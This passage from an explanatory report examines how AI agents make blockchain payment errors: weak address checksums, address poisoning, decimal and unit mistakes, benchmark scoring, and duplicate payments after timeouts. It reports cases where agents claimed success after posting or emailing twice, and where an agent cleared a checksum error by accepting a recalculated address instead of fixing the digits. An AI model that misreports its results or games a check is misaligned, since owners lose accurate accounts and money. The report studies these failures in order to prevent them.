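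If someone miscopies even one digit, the hash changes completely, and the required case of every letter is effectively chosen again at random. Each position in a random address holds a letter with probability 6/16, and that letter has the wrong case half the time. The error therefore shows at a given position with probability 3/16. The chance that it shows at none of the 40 positions is (13/16)^40, or about 0.025% (1 in 4,000).

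The protection depends on how many letters an address contains, because only letters contribute to it. A typical address has 15 letters, and about 1 error in 33,000 (2^15) goes undetected. With only eight letters, the rate rises to 1 in 256. The average across addresses is 1 in 4,000 because the few with hardly any letters account for a large share of the undetected errors.

The checksum is a decent filter for random copying errors. If an agent miscopied one address in 10,000 (an invented figure) and its software always enforced the checksum, about one payment in 40 million would go to the wrong address because of a copying error.

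The "always" is doubtful, though, because software generally treats an address in all lower case as having no checksum and accepts any 40 digits. Most of the typing mistakes that Tsuchiya and colleagues found presumably got through this way, or in programs that did not check, since the checksum would have stopped nearly all of them. Agents' developers can also discard the checksum by accident. *INTENT2TX* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models write Ethereum transactions, includes a sample request that gives the recipient's address in mixed case, but the reference answer beside it gives the same address in lower case. A system trained on such answers would learn to write addresses that software cannot check.

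An agent can also lose the checksum's protection by correcting the checksum instead of the address. In *Towards LLM-assisted High-Quality Property Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts* (Wahid, Hassan and colleagues, 2026), three older models, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote test code for smart contracts. Some of the code contained addresses with invalid checksums, and the compiler rejected it. These were sample values, so no money was at risk. But the compiler's error message includes a "correct checksummed address", which is the same digits with the capitalization recalculated. An agent that pastes it in clears the error and keeps any wrong digit. A function in web3.py, a widely used Python library, has the same effect because it converts whatever address it receives into a properly capitalized one.

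Most of the other errors in the table pass the checksum test. The null address has no letters, so its capitalization can't be wrong. An outdated address still has a valid checksum, and so does the right address on the wrong network, because the checksum does not include the network. A thief's look-alike also passes because it is a real address with its own valid checksum.

### Bitcoin and Solana addresses

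Bitcoin has had a much stronger checksum than Ethereum from the start. Its older addresses use Base58, an alphabet of 58 letters and digits that leaves out zero, capital O, capital I and small l because people confuse them. Each address includes a four-byte checksum that misses about one random error in 4.3 billion (2^32), roughly a millionth of Ethereum's average rate. Bitcoin's newer format, Bech32, uses 32 characters and ends with a six-character checksum. This checksum catches any error in up to four characters and misses fewer than one in a billion of the rest. Writing a Bech32 address in all lowercase doesn't weaken the checksum, because it does not depend on case.

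Solana addresses, by contrast, have no checksum. Each is 32 bytes written in Base58, usually 43 or 44 characters long. If a model changes one character, the result will usually still decode to 32 bytes. Software can also test whether those bytes could be a public key, but about half of all random values pass. It can't simply reject the rest, because Solana programs deliberately use addresses that are not valid public keys. An agent that pays on both networks is therefore almost completely protected against copying errors on Bitcoin but has very little protection on Solana.

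### When the model has no address to copy

INTENT2TX shows what models do when they have to fill in an address themselves. Pan and colleagues started from real Ethereum transactions made between March 2025 and January 2026. For each one, they had a language model write a request that a user might have made, such as swapping one token for another. This produced 29,921 tasks that need one transaction and 1,575 that need several. They then gave samples of the requests to 16 models, which had to turn them back into transactions.

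They scored the answers in two ways. An exact match needs the right contract, the right function and the right value in every field. The other score comes from running both the model's transaction and the original on a copy of Ethereum, set to the block before the original took place, and comparing the changes in balances to within 1%. Each model did the tasks once with instructions alone and once with three similar solved examples. These are some of the results for single transactions:

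| Model | Exact match, no examples | Exact match, with examples | Intended result, no examples | Intended result, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 6% | 39% | 54% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 41% | 47% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 42% | 62% | 69% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 4% | 33% | 48% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 19% | 21% | 49% |

The exact-match figures understate the models' performance. In one printed example, the correct answer includes a deadline that was not in the request, so no model could have matched it. The simulation better indicates what would happen to real funds, and even there the best score was 71%. Tasks with several transactions were harder by the exact-match measure, and no model scored above 32% on them.

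Many of the failures would have lost little money because the transaction would not have run. The costly failures were transactions that ran but did something other than what was asked. Without examples, these made up 1% to 8% of the tasks, depending on the model, and with examples no more than 5%. Pan and colleagues do not say how many involved a wrong address.

The researchers also made address errors less likely by giving every model an address book with nearly 50 popular tokens and services. They wanted to test planning without penalizing models for bad memory. A real agent without such a list would presumably do worse.

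The clearest address error occurred outside that list. Ministral 14B, a small model, was asked to call a "Permissioned Dispute Game" contract without being given its address, and it filled in the null address. This is a single printed case, and the error was hard to avoid because the instructions required a transaction in a fixed format and allowed no explanations, so the model could not answer that it did not know the address. A payment tool with a required address field and no way to decline creates the same situation.

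A model can also give the right address for a token that isn't in the address book. In another printed example, Claude Opus 4.5 had to transfer two lesser-known tokens that weren't listed, Bounce and SPELL. It gave both contract addresses correctly, either from memory or from solved examples. This is a little worrying, because someone who sees a model give correct addresses may stop checking them.

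Copying an address from a request is easier than recalling one. In the three printed examples, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Opus 4.5 each copied the recipient's address correctly but got an amount wrong, and Llama also chose the wrong function. Three hand-picked examples can't establish an error rate for copying, and INTENT2TX doesn't report one. A rate would matter most for long conversations with several similar addresses, but these requests were only a sentence or two long.

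### Address poisoning

In *address poisoning*, a thief tricks someone into copying the wrong address from their transaction history. Wallets and websites often shorten an address to its first and last few characters. The thief generates an address with the same beginning and end as one the victim has paid, and gets it into the victim's history. If the victim later copies the thief's address to make a payment, the money goes to the thief.

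The thief cannot directly calculate the private key for a chosen address and has to pick random keys, work out the address for each and keep any that match. Each hexadecimal digit has a one in 16 chance of matching, so matching the first four and last four takes an average of 16^8, or about 4.3 billion, tries. Tsuchiya and colleagues measured 516 million tries a second on one graphics processor, which would need about eight seconds. An ordinary laptop running their fastest code made about 82,000 tries a second and would need 15 hours.

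Thieves usually search for look-alikes of many addresses at once. With 1,000 targets, the expected number of tries per match falls by a factor of 1,000, and the same laptop finds a look-alike about once a minute. If the thief also wants to match the EIP-55 capitalization, each visible letter doubles the work. Eight characters contain three letters on average, so the graphics processor would need about a minute instead of eight seconds.

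A bigger alphabet helps more, because matching eight Base58 characters, as on Solana, takes about 30,000 times as many tries as matching eight hexadecimal ones. Bitcoin's newer addresses are easier to imitate than their alphabet suggests, because ordinary ones all begin with "bc1q". If a wallet shows only the first four and last four characters, a thief has to match only the last four, which takes about a million tries. Bitcoin users are still less exposed, according to Tsuchiya and colleagues, because most Bitcoin addresses receive money once, spend it once and are never used again.

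The thief then has three ways to get the look-alike into the victim's history:

- **A tiny transfer.** The look-alike address sends the victim a small amount of a genuine token.
- **A zero-value transfer.** Common token contracts let anyone record a transfer of nothing between any two accounts, so the thief records one from the victim to the look-alike. As *There Will Be Spam* (2026) explains, no balance changes, but the contract still announces a transfer. The victim's history then shows what looks like an earlier payment to the thief.
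- **A counterfeit token transfer.** The thief creates a worthless token with a name such as "USDTT" and writes its contract so that it can show the victim sending it. The amount can be the same as in the victim's genuine payment.

Tsuchiya and colleagues found about 270 million attempts against 17 million addresses between July 2022 and June 2024. Only 6,633 payments went to the thieves, worth $83.8 million in total. Thieves keep trying because the attack makes money on average, even though nearly every attempt fails. On Ethereum, about one attempt in 10,000 succeeded. The median loss was $2,160, but the average was over $45,000, so the thieves earned about $4.57 per attempt and spent roughly a dollar. On BSC, they earned less than two cents per attempt and spent about one cent.

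The $83.8 million is a minimum, because the study covered only a few dollar-pegged tokens. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) included ether and 100 tokens, and put losses on Ethereum alone at $166.31 million in 4,209 payments between November 2022 and May 2025. It required fewer matching digits than Tsuchiya and colleagues did, so its count may include a few chance matches.

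The security company Blockaid reports a far higher success rate. Its *address poisoning the growing threat draining millions from crypto users* counts 65.4 million poisoning transactions since January 2025 and says that about 1 in 200 succeeded. Part of the difference may come from counting transactions rather than transfers, because one transaction can contain more than 100 poisoning transfers. The success rate that Tsuchiya and colleagues found on Ethereum rises to about 1 in 1,000 when counted by transaction. Blockaid's rate is still five times higher, and the company sells protection against such attacks. Blockaid also says that poisoning has sped up since Ethereum's fees fell in December 2025, which is easier to believe given how thin the thieves' profit margins were on BSC.

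In one of the largest known losses, in May 2024, a payer sent 0.05 ether to a new address, possibly as a test. Within minutes, the thief placed a look-alike address with the same first four and last six digits in the payer's history, using one transfer of no ether and another of 0.05 counterfeit tokens. About an hour later, the payer sent the look-alike 1,155 WBTC (a token that represents bitcoin), worth about $70 million (Dau and colleagues). Matching ten digits takes one graphics processor about 35 minutes on average, so the thief probably had several or was trying to match many addresses at once.

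In this case the thief held the key to the receiving address and could return the money. Tsuchiya and colleagues cite a press report from the same month that the thief did so. They also describe a $20 million theft of USDT in which Tether blocked the thief's address within an hour. If WBTC or USDT is sent to a mistyped address, nobody holds the key needed to return it, and the sender can recover the loss only if the issuer is willing to replace the tokens.

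These are best read as losses by people, although a blockchain does not record whether a person, a simple script or an AI agent chose an address. An agent has one clear advantage over a person, which is that it can work with all 40 digits and use ordinary code to compare them exactly. Comparing only part of the address is not enough, even for a program. One group of thieves produced look-alikes with 20 matching digits, at an estimated computing cost of up to $1.7 million, though matching all 40 is not feasible for anyone.

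But an exact comparison needs a correct address to compare with. If the owner says "pay the same supplier as last week", the agent will probably look in the wallet's history, where the thief has planted the look-alike. Restricting the agent to addresses it has paid before would not be enough, because about 88% of poisoning attempts on Ethereum look like payments out of the victim's account, according to Dau and colleagues. To detect these, the agent's software has to ignore transfers of zero and identify each token by its contract address, since a counterfeit can copy a token's name. A list of permitted recipients that the owner drew up separately would avoid the problem.

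Agents that read transfers directly from the blockchain get an unfiltered list, so they may also miss protections that some wallets and websites now give people. In December 2024, Tsuchiya and colleagues poisoned one of their own accounts, then viewed it through popular wallets and websites a few weeks later. Trust Wallet and Phantom hid the zero-value and counterfeit transfers but not the tiny ones, and the website Etherscan soon flagged all three kinds.

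Agents may also be attractive targets for thieves. Tsuchiya and colleagues found that accounts that had made more transfers tended to receive more poisoning attempts, with a rank correlation of 0.7. Agents that pay for web services make many transfers. Most of their wallets probably hold too little to justify a one-dollar attempt on Ethereum, but thieves can be less selective on a network where an attempt costs a cent.

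## Sending the wrong amount: units and decimals

Amounts have no checksum, and usually no second record to compare them with. The network accepts any whole number that the balance covers, even one a thousand times too large.

A payment has the wrong amount when it moves a different number of base units than the instruction called for. This can happen when the agent or its software uses the wrong number of decimals, pays in the wrong currency, mistakes a price or some other figure for a quantity, or garbles a number while storing it. An agent told to send half its balance can also overpay despite correct arithmetic if it is wrong about the balance. Better handling of units would not prevent that factual error.

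### Converting to base units

The rule for converting an amount is:

base units = displayed amount × 10^decimals

| Currency | Decimals | Base units in 1 | Base units in 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| USDC | 6 | 1,000,000 | 250,000,000 |
| SOL, Solana's own currency | 9 | 1,000,000,000 | 250,000,000,000 |
| Ether | 18 | 10^18 | 2.5 × 10^20 |

A token's creators choose how many decimals it has. A transfer contains only the final whole number, so the transaction doesn't show how many decimals the sender used to calculate it. Tokens with the same name can also have different decimals on different blockchains. USDT has 6 on Ethereum and 18 on BSC.

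Suppose an agent has to send 250 USDC but uses ether's 18 decimals instead of USDC's 6. It writes 250 × 10^18 base units, which equals 250 trillion USDC. No account holds that much, so the transfer fails and the owner loses only the transaction fee.

Now suppose the agent has to pay a bill of 250 DAI, a dollar-pegged token with 18 decimals, but uses 6 decimals, as it would for USDC. This transfer succeeds and sends only 250,000,000 base units, or 0.00000000025 DAI. The owner has lost almost nothing, but the agent treats the bill as paid when it is still due.

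In both cases the error is a factor of a trillion, which makes it fairly safe. Smaller errors are more dangerous because the account may hold enough to cover the wrong amount. WBTC has 8 decimals, and an agent that used 8 for USDC would send 25,000 USDC instead of 250. With SOL's 9 decimals, it would send 250,000. A model that writes out base units can also miscount the zeros. The correct figure for 250 DAI has 21 digits, and one extra zero turns the payment into 2,500 DAI, which many accounts could cover.

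### Approvals and slippage limits

A transfer that is a trillion times too large fails because the balance is too small. Other fields in a transaction have no such protection, so the same mistake has different effects:

| Field | 18 decimals used instead of 6 | 6 decimals used instead of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Fails | Sends almost nothing |
| Approval | Succeeds, and lets the spender take the whole balance | Succeeds, but the next step fails |
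| Slippage limit | The swap fails | The swap succeeds with no protection |

An approval moves no money, so the token's contract does not check it against the balance. If the agent tries to approve 250 USDC but uses 18 decimals, it permits the other contract to withdraw 250 trillion. That covers all the USDC in the account and any that arrives later. The swap then goes through as usual, so the agent gets no sign that anything is wrong. Many trading sites ask for unlimited approvals anyway, so the agent may be no worse off than an ordinary user. But an owner who meant to limit the approval to 250 USDC has lost that protection without knowing it.

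A broken slippage limit is just as hard to notice. Say an agent swaps 1,000 USDC for DAI and wants to receive at least 990. If it encodes that limit with 6 decimals instead of DAI's 18, the limit becomes 0.00000000099 DAI, a trillion times too low. In a quiet market the agent still gets about 1,000 DAI, so the mistake goes unnoticed. But another trader who sees the pending swap can buy DAI first, let the agent buy at the higher price this causes, and then sell. A correct limit would have kept the agent's loss to about 10 DAI, but with the broken one the loss depends on how far the other trader can move the price.

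### Wrong currency, or a price taken for a quantity

An agent can get the decimals right and still misunderstand what the number refers to. Suppose one SOL costs $100 and an agent's own token costs half a cent. "Send him 4 SOL" means $400 in SOL. "Send him $4 in SOL" means 0.04 SOL. "Send him 4 SOL's worth of our token" means 80,000 tokens. If the agent reads the last request as "4 of our token", it sends two cents' worth. An agent named Lobstar Wilde lost much more than 4 SOL after a stranger asked it for that amount, although it seems to have misjudged what its wallet held. The Bithumb employee who entered bitcoin instead of won made a currency error without AI.

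*ReflectPO* (2026), a paper about training agents to recover from mistakes, describes the same error in a budgeting tool. The user wanted a limit equivalent to 20,000 Chinese yuan, but the tool's field took US dollars. The agent had to correct the limit to the converted amount, $2,857.14. Entering 20,000 would have set a valid limit that was seven times the intended amount. The agent could correct the limit because changing a budget setting moves no money.

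An agent can also mistake a price for a quantity. If told to buy one SOL at $100, it might buy 100 SOL for $10,000. Prices can be in the wrong currency too, a mistake that cost users of the lending platform Moonwell a lot of money in February 2026.

Moonwell's borrowers deposit tokens as security for their loans. If the security becomes worth too little, other users can *liquidate* the loan by repaying part of it in return for some of the borrower's tokens. To value the tokens, Moonwell uses an *oracle*, a program that supplies prices to smart contracts. One of the tokens was cbETH, which represents ether that Coinbase has staked. Each cbETH was worth 1.12 ether, so the oracle had to multiply 1.12 by the dollar price of ether to get a dollar price. According to Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, the oracle used only the exchange rate with ether. It therefore priced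 cbETH at $1.12, when the market price was about $2,200.

Sound loans now looked almost worthless, and liquidators could take one cbETH by repaying roughly a dollar of debt. They took about 1,096 cbETH. Other users posted a little collateral, borrowed cbETH at the false price and kept it. Rekt's *Moonwell* reports that a risk-management firm noticed within four minutes and cut new borrowing of cbETH to almost nothing. But liquidations continued because correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days. Moonwell was left with about $1.78 million in bad debt.

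A Moonwell contributor submitted the faulty code, which Protos reports was co-written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That does not establish whether the person or the model made the mistake. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* notes that another mispriced token had already cost the platform almost $3.7 million in November 2025. No agent with a wallet made these payments, so the case is evidence about financial code written with AI help. Still, an agent that reads "cbETH: 1.12" from a price tool has to work out the same missing unit, with much less time for review.

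### Numbers that code rounds or garbles

Many programs store numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The usual version is exact for every whole number up to 2^53, about 9 quadrillion. That many base units equals 9 billion USDC but only 0.009 ether, so almost any realistic amount of ether can lose its last digits. In Python, for example, multiplying 1.1 by 10^18 and converting the result to a whole number gives 1,100,000,000,000,000,128.

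The extra 128 base units of ether are worth far less than a cent. They matter mainly when an agent sends everything it has, because even one base unit too many makes the transfer fail. Changing a number's format can do much more harm. JavaScript, which many wallets use, prints numbers of 10^21 or more in the form "1e+21". A program that reads back only the leading digits gets 1. For a token with 18 decimals, that turns a payment of 1,000 tokens into one base unit.

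An error of this type produced one of the largest accidental fees on Ethereum. On 27 September 2021, a user deposited 100,000 USDT with the trading service rhino.fi, then called DeversiFi, and paid a fee of 7,676 ether, about $23 million. The company's post-mortem attributes the fee to a fraction used where only whole numbers were allowed.

DeversiFi's software estimated fees from recent blocks, and the estimate sometimes included a fraction. The code library that built the transactions could not handle fractions, but it failed to report an error because it converted the number to raw bytes before the check that would have caught the fraction. In the company's example, a fee rate of 33,974,230,439.550003 became 35,624,562,649,959,629, about a million times too high.

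The user's last chance to notice was on the screen of a hardware wallet, a small device that stores the private key and asks for confirmation. These devices sometimes displayed very large fees in hexadecimal. In one of the company's later tests, the screen showed B526167CF91FECE4, meaning about 13 ether per unit of computation. An agent could easily convert that figure, but it would catch the problem only if its software compared the fee with something before signing.

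Most wallets that hit this bug held too little ether to pay the fee, so their transactions failed. Users tried again, and the second attempt usually worked because the new estimate was a whole number. DeversiFi had seen the occasional failures but found them hard to tell from ordinary network problems. An agent that automatically retries failed payments would hide the same warning sign. The company has since capped fees and treats every failed transaction as a possible bug.

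The user got nearly all the money back. The miner who had received the fee used an account at Binance, and Binance passed DeversiFi's contact details to the miner. That evening the miner agreed to return 7,626 ether, and DeversiFi let the miner keep the other 50.

### What EVM-QuestBench measures

*EVM-QuestBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can turn plain-language requests into correct transactions on a copy of BSC. Its 107 tasks include 62 single actions, such as a transfer or an approval, and 45 workflows of two to six steps, such as approving a token and then swapping it. In each round, the test software picks one of several wordings and draws new amounts at random, so a model can't rely on a memorized answer. The model writes a short program that builds the transaction. It has no payment tool to convert the units, so getting the amount right is harder in this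 test than it is for many real agents.

The researchers ran 20 models through all the tasks five times. Each task is worth up to 100 points, for a maximum of 10,700. Some of the results:

| Model | Average points | Single actions passed, of 62 | Workflows passed, of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,236 | 35.0 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7,863 | 36.6 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5 | 7,774 | 31.6 | 38.0 |
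| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6,709 | 21.6 | 38.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5,588 | 24.8 | 13.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score, 77% of the maximum, but the scoring gives partial credit to transactions that send the wrong amount. A typical single action gets 30 points if the transaction succeeds, 20 if it calls the right contract, 20 if it calls the right function and 30 if balances or approvals change as they should. If the task is to send 50 USDT and the model sends 5, the transaction succeeds and calls the transfer function of the USDT contract. It fails only the last check, so it gets 70 of the 100 points.

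Yang and colleagues set the pass mark at 60 points, so this would pass, but the caption to their results table defines a pass as meeting every check, so it would fail. The workflow results fit the 60-point definition better. A workflow earns nothing unless it reaches the right end state, and loses points if it takes too many steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed only 13 workflows, which could earn at most 1,300 points, but its workflow total was 2,367. It must have completed other workflows in too many steps to reach the pass mark. It is therefore unclear whether every "passed" single action moved the right amount.

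The weights also differ between tasks. For the request "Transfer 15% of my BNB balance", where BNB is BSC's own currency, the amount counts for 20 points and the resulting balances for 30. A transfer of the wrong amount would earn 50 points and fail under either definition.

Some weaker models misread this request and sent 15 BNB instead of 15% of the balance. The test account starts with 100 BNB, and if it had still held that amount, the error would have been marked correct. The paper reports that the check caught the error, so preparing the account had presumably used some of the BNB.

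The paper gives no overall rate of wrong amounts. It reports that all 10,700 attempts were either exact or complete failures, apart from 72 with tiny rounding differences. That is hard to reconcile with the 15 BNB transfers, which went through with the wrong amount and should have earned partial credit. Yang and colleagues did not release the models' individual answers, so nobody else can count the wrong payments.

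The models did better on workflows than on single actions, probably in part because they could look up balances and retry after an error. Retrying is a reasonable response to a failed transaction, but it can't undo a successful payment of the wrong amount, and testing on a copied chain does not penalize one more than the other. The copy also has no rival traders, so a swap with a useless slippage limit still returns the full amount. The researchers say their swap checks can examine the limit, but they don't say how many points it is worth.

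All 20 models date from 2025, and current models probably make fewer mistakes with units. A higher score would not prove this, though, because the tasks are public and newer models may have trained on them. *EVM QuestBench*, the task collection, warns about this and about relying on its results to protect real assets. It also lists forgetting to convert the amount to base units as a common mistake in approvals. More recent research deals with longer jobs. *DeFiFlowBench* (2026) examines whether financial workflows that models write from plain requests can run safely, and *ChainClaw* (2026) presents a framework for making agents' blockchain transactions more reliable.

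### Designing the amount field

A tool's designer can prevent some of these errors or add new ones. Coinbase's send command, which switches to base units for numbers above 100 with no decimal point, makes the payment depend on how the model writes the amount:

| Amount entered | Amount sent under the documented rule |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100 USDC |
| 101 | 0.000101 USDC |
| 250 | 0.00025 USDC |
| 250.00 | 250 USDC |

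An agent that enters "250" to pay a $250 invoice therefore sends a fortieth of a cent. The instructions for agents are even less clear. Tessl's *Sending Tokens*, a copy of Coinbase's skill file, describes base units as numbers with "no decimal or > 100". Read literally, this includes both 25 and 250.00. The file tells the agent to assume that most people won't send more than 100 USDC. That is probably true, and the rule at least errs towards paying too little, but it fails on the larger payments that an owner would most want the agent to get right.

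A dollar sign can also change the amount. Agents often run the command through a Unix *shell*, a program that executes typed commands. The shell replaces "$2" with a stored value, which is normally empty, so when an agent correctly writes "$250", the wallet receives 50 and sends 50 USDC. Single quotation marks around the amount prevent this, and the copy on Tessl tells agents to use them. Coinbase's documentation shows an example with "$5.00" in double quotation marks, which don't prevent it.

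A better tool takes an amount and a token, such as "250" and "USDC", and leaves the conversion to ordinary code. The code reads the token's number of decimals from its contract on the payment network, then multiplies using whole-number arithmetic. It should reject an amount with more decimal places than the token has instead of rounding it. This nearly eliminates wrong-decimals errors, and the model no longer has to count zeros.

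A tool that converts amounts into a token's base units can't correct a wrong number or currency chosen by the model. If the owner says 15% and the model requests 15 BNB, the tool will send 15 BNB. The model may also convert the amount itself before the tool converts it again. A transfer of 250 USDC then becomes a request for 250 million USDC, which nearly always fails because the wallet doesn't hold that much. The same mistake could succeed with a very cheap token, of which an agent may hold hundreds of millions.

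Designers can make these remaining errors less likely by using separate fields for fixed amounts, percentages and "everything", so that the model cannot enter 15% as 15. They can also require a currency with every number. Showing the owner the payment's value in dollars before signing would reveal many currency errors, since the owner is unlikely to confuse $400 with two cents. But the dollar value will be wrong if the price used to calculate it is wrong. Moonwell's oracle, for example, would have valued a $2,200 payment at $1.12.

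## Acting on a false picture of the wallet or the market

An agent can pay the right address, convert the amount correctly and still make a bad payment because it is wrong about what the wallet holds, what it has already paid or how a market works. Comparing the transaction with what the agent intended won't catch the error, because the two match. The agent is already wrong when it decides to pay, whereas in state drift the blockchain changes between the check and the payment.

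A wallet can have more than one balance. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) defines a wallet's state as a function *s*(*w*, *c*, *a*, *p*). Its value is the balance that the owner of recovery phrase *w* (a list of words from which software derives the wallet's keys) has on blockchain *c*, at address *a*, in protocol *p*. On the trading platform Hyperliquid, for example, moving money from ordinary trading to futures trading changes *p* but not *c* or *a*.

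An agent that checks only one combination can conclude that the wallet is empty when there is plenty of money elsewhere. Even a complete list of balances doesn't show where the money came from, which mattered a great deal in the case of the agent Lobstar Wilde.

### Lobstar Wilde's 52 million tokens

Around 20 February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave the AI agent Lobstar Wilde a Solana wallet with $50,000 in SOL, an account on X and the task of turning the money into $1 million. He describes what happened next in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash.

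Strangers created a token called LOBSTAR, directed its trading fees to the agent's wallet and gave the wallet 5% of the supply. The agent developed a habit of answering people who begged on X by buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, sending it to them and mocking them in public. Pash found this amusing and let it continue.

On 22 February Pash found that the agent had stopped working. The model's provider was rejecting the whole conversation because it contained a tool call with a name over 200 characters long. When a conversation gets long, OpenClaw, the framework Pash used, normally prompts the model to save anything important to files and then has it summarize the conversation. But the saving step ran only when a conversation was nearly full, and the summary needed a working call to the model. Pash had to start a new session with an empty conversation.

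The files survived, so the new session still had the agent's personality and its list of tools. But the agent had never written down that it owned the gifted tokens. Pash told it to catch up by reading its old conversations. It recovered the habit of tipping beggars from them, but not the size of its holdings.

Then a user, Treasure David, replied to one of its posts, claiming that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR and checked its balance. It found about 52 million tokens, assumed it had just bought them all, and sent them. *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars* (Chloe, 2026) gives the number as 52,439,283 and the time as 16:32 UTC.

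Pash blames the restart, but the agent didn't need to remember the gift. It could have checked its balance before and after the purchase and subtracted to find how many tokens it had bought. The price should also have looked wrong, because $300 for 52 million tokens is roughly a thousandth of what LOBSTAR cost at the time. The agent could also read its old conversations, which presumably included the earlier balance checks.

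### A misplaced decimal point or a forgotten gift

Many people on X preferred a simpler explanation. ForkLog reports one user's theory that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misread a number from another program and sent a thousand times as many.

At the time, 4 SOL was worth about $310, so 52,439 tokens would have been the right amount if each cost $0.0059. Reports value the whole transfer at between $250,000 and $442,000, or $0.0048 to $0.0084 per token. The required price is within that range, so the theory is possible, but this is weak evidence for it because the range is wide. 4 SOL would have bought about 65,000 tokens at the lowest price and about 37,000 at the highest.

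The resemblance between 52,439 tokens and 4 SOL is also weaker evidence of a misplaced decimal point than it looks, because anyone searching for such an error can choose how many places to move the point. Even if the balance had nothing to do with the request, there would be about a one in four chance that moving the point produced a number between 37,000 and 65,000. Solana tokens usually have six or nine decimals, so confusing tokens with base units would normally shift the number by six or nine places rather than three.

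The bigger problem is that the agent sent its entire balance. If it had multiplied the right amount by a thousand, it would be an unlikely coincidence for the result to equal that balance. In Pash's account, the two numbers match because the agent sent whatever the balance check returned.

One version of the decimal theory avoids the coincidence. The agent may have misread its balance as 52,439 tokens and assumed it had just bought them, which would explain why the number didn't look suspicious. This version adds a detail to Pash's explanation rather than replacing it, because the agent would still have mistaken its whole balance for the purchase.

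Pash's account of the crash has some indirect support. OpenClaw's *Agents*, the record of a change to the framework's code, shows that its developers added a check on the names of stored tool calls. Pash says a fix existed and he was running an older version. But nothing confirms that this was the same bug, and he is the only source for the agent's reasoning.

### How much the agent lost

The recipient sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. That is 9% to 16% of their reported value. ForkLog valued the tokens at about $250,000 when the agent sent them and $440,000 after the price rose. Godbole (2026), in *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile to X sad story*, reports that the agent's post about the transfer showed $441,788. Pash's headline figure is $450,000, which *Holding Agents Accountable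 with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) rightly treats as the operator's estimate.

All of these valuations multiply the number of tokens by the latest price, which applies only to a small sale. Many tokens trade through a *pool*, a smart contract that holds two currencies and sets the price from the ratio between them. In the simplest kind, if the pool holds *T* tokens and *S* dollars, somebody who sells *N* tokens receives

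*S* × *N* / (*T* + *N*)

before fees. This is always less than *S*, however many tokens the seller has. If one such pool had absorbed the whole sale with nobody else trading, proceeds of $40,000 would mean that it held only about $44,000 to $48,000.

The agent couldn't have sold its tokens for $450,000 either, so $40,000 is a better estimate of what it gave away that afternoon. An agent that calculates its net worth from the latest price is wrong about what its wallet is worth, even if it counts every token correctly.

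Some people suspected that Pash had staged the incident, and he benefited from the attention. The agent's wallet earned fees whenever anyone traded LOBSTAR, and he says it held over $300,000 by the end of the day. Godbole quotes an X user who noticed that the recipient had moved the $40,000 to another wallet that already contained $50,000. This is weak evidence of staging, since many people have two wallets. MEXC's *AI Crypto Trading Bot Sends $441K by Mistake, Then Token Surges 190%* (2026), a reposted news report, mentions speculation that the recipient was connected to Pash but says no verified evidence supports it. It also gives the number of tokens as 1.4 million, which contradicts the other reports, so it isn't strong evidence for either side.

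If the transfer was staged, it is not evidence of how agents fail. There was a motive to stage it, but there is no good evidence that anyone did, and the error Pash describes is believable for an agent that checks its balance only after buying.

### Paying twice after a timeout

A crash can also erase an agent's record of a payment. Suppose an agent pays Alice 25 USDC and its session crashes before the confirmation arrives. The new session finds her bill still marked unpaid and pays it again.

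An agent can send a duplicate payment even if it remembers the first attempt. When a payment tool times out, the agent can't tell whether the request failed, succeeded without the reply getting through, or is still in progress. Retrying is right only if the request failed, because otherwise the agent may pay twice.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tests how recent models handle such faults in tasks that include publishing posts and sending emails. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 got a timeout while publishing a LinkedIn post. It listed the account's recent posts, apparently did not find the new one, and published again. The first request then went through late, so the post appeared twice, and the agent reported the task as completed. In another run with the same fault, GPT-6 Astra published only once. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, sent an email twice after a server error and also reported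 success.

These are individual runs and involve no payments, but the LinkedIn case applies directly to blockchain transfers. An agent that checks the blockchain after a timeout and finds no transfer may have checked too early, because a transaction with a low fee can wait minutes or longer before it enters a block.

The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, an identifier that stays the same on every attempt at one action. The receiving system keeps a list of keys and ignores repeats. When Claude Opus 5.5 attached such a key to a social media post in another test, it could retry after the timeout without checking anything. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key as

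*k* = hash(agent, type of action, contents, time period)

If the receiving system doesn't support keys, the paper's software retries only after checking that the action hasn't succeeded. The paper acknowledges that this leaves a small window for duplicates.

Including the time period in the key lets an agent make the same payment again next week. But if the period is an hour, an agent that pays at 10:59, crashes and recalculates the key at 11:01 gets a different key and pays twice. Two genuine payments of the same amount to the same supplier within the same hour would also share a key, so the system would drop one of them. An invoice number avoids both problems because it identifies the debt.

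The sequence numbers on Ethereum transactions offer related protection, because the network executes each of an account's numbers only once and in order. Suppose the payment to Alice is number 57 and the software gets no reply:

| What the software does next | If payment 57 went through, or still might | If payment 57 never reached the network |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the same signed transaction again | Pays once | Pays once |
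| Signs a new payment, also numbered 57 | Pays once | Pays once |
| Signs a new payment numbered 58 | Pays twice | Pays nothing until another transaction uses number 57 |

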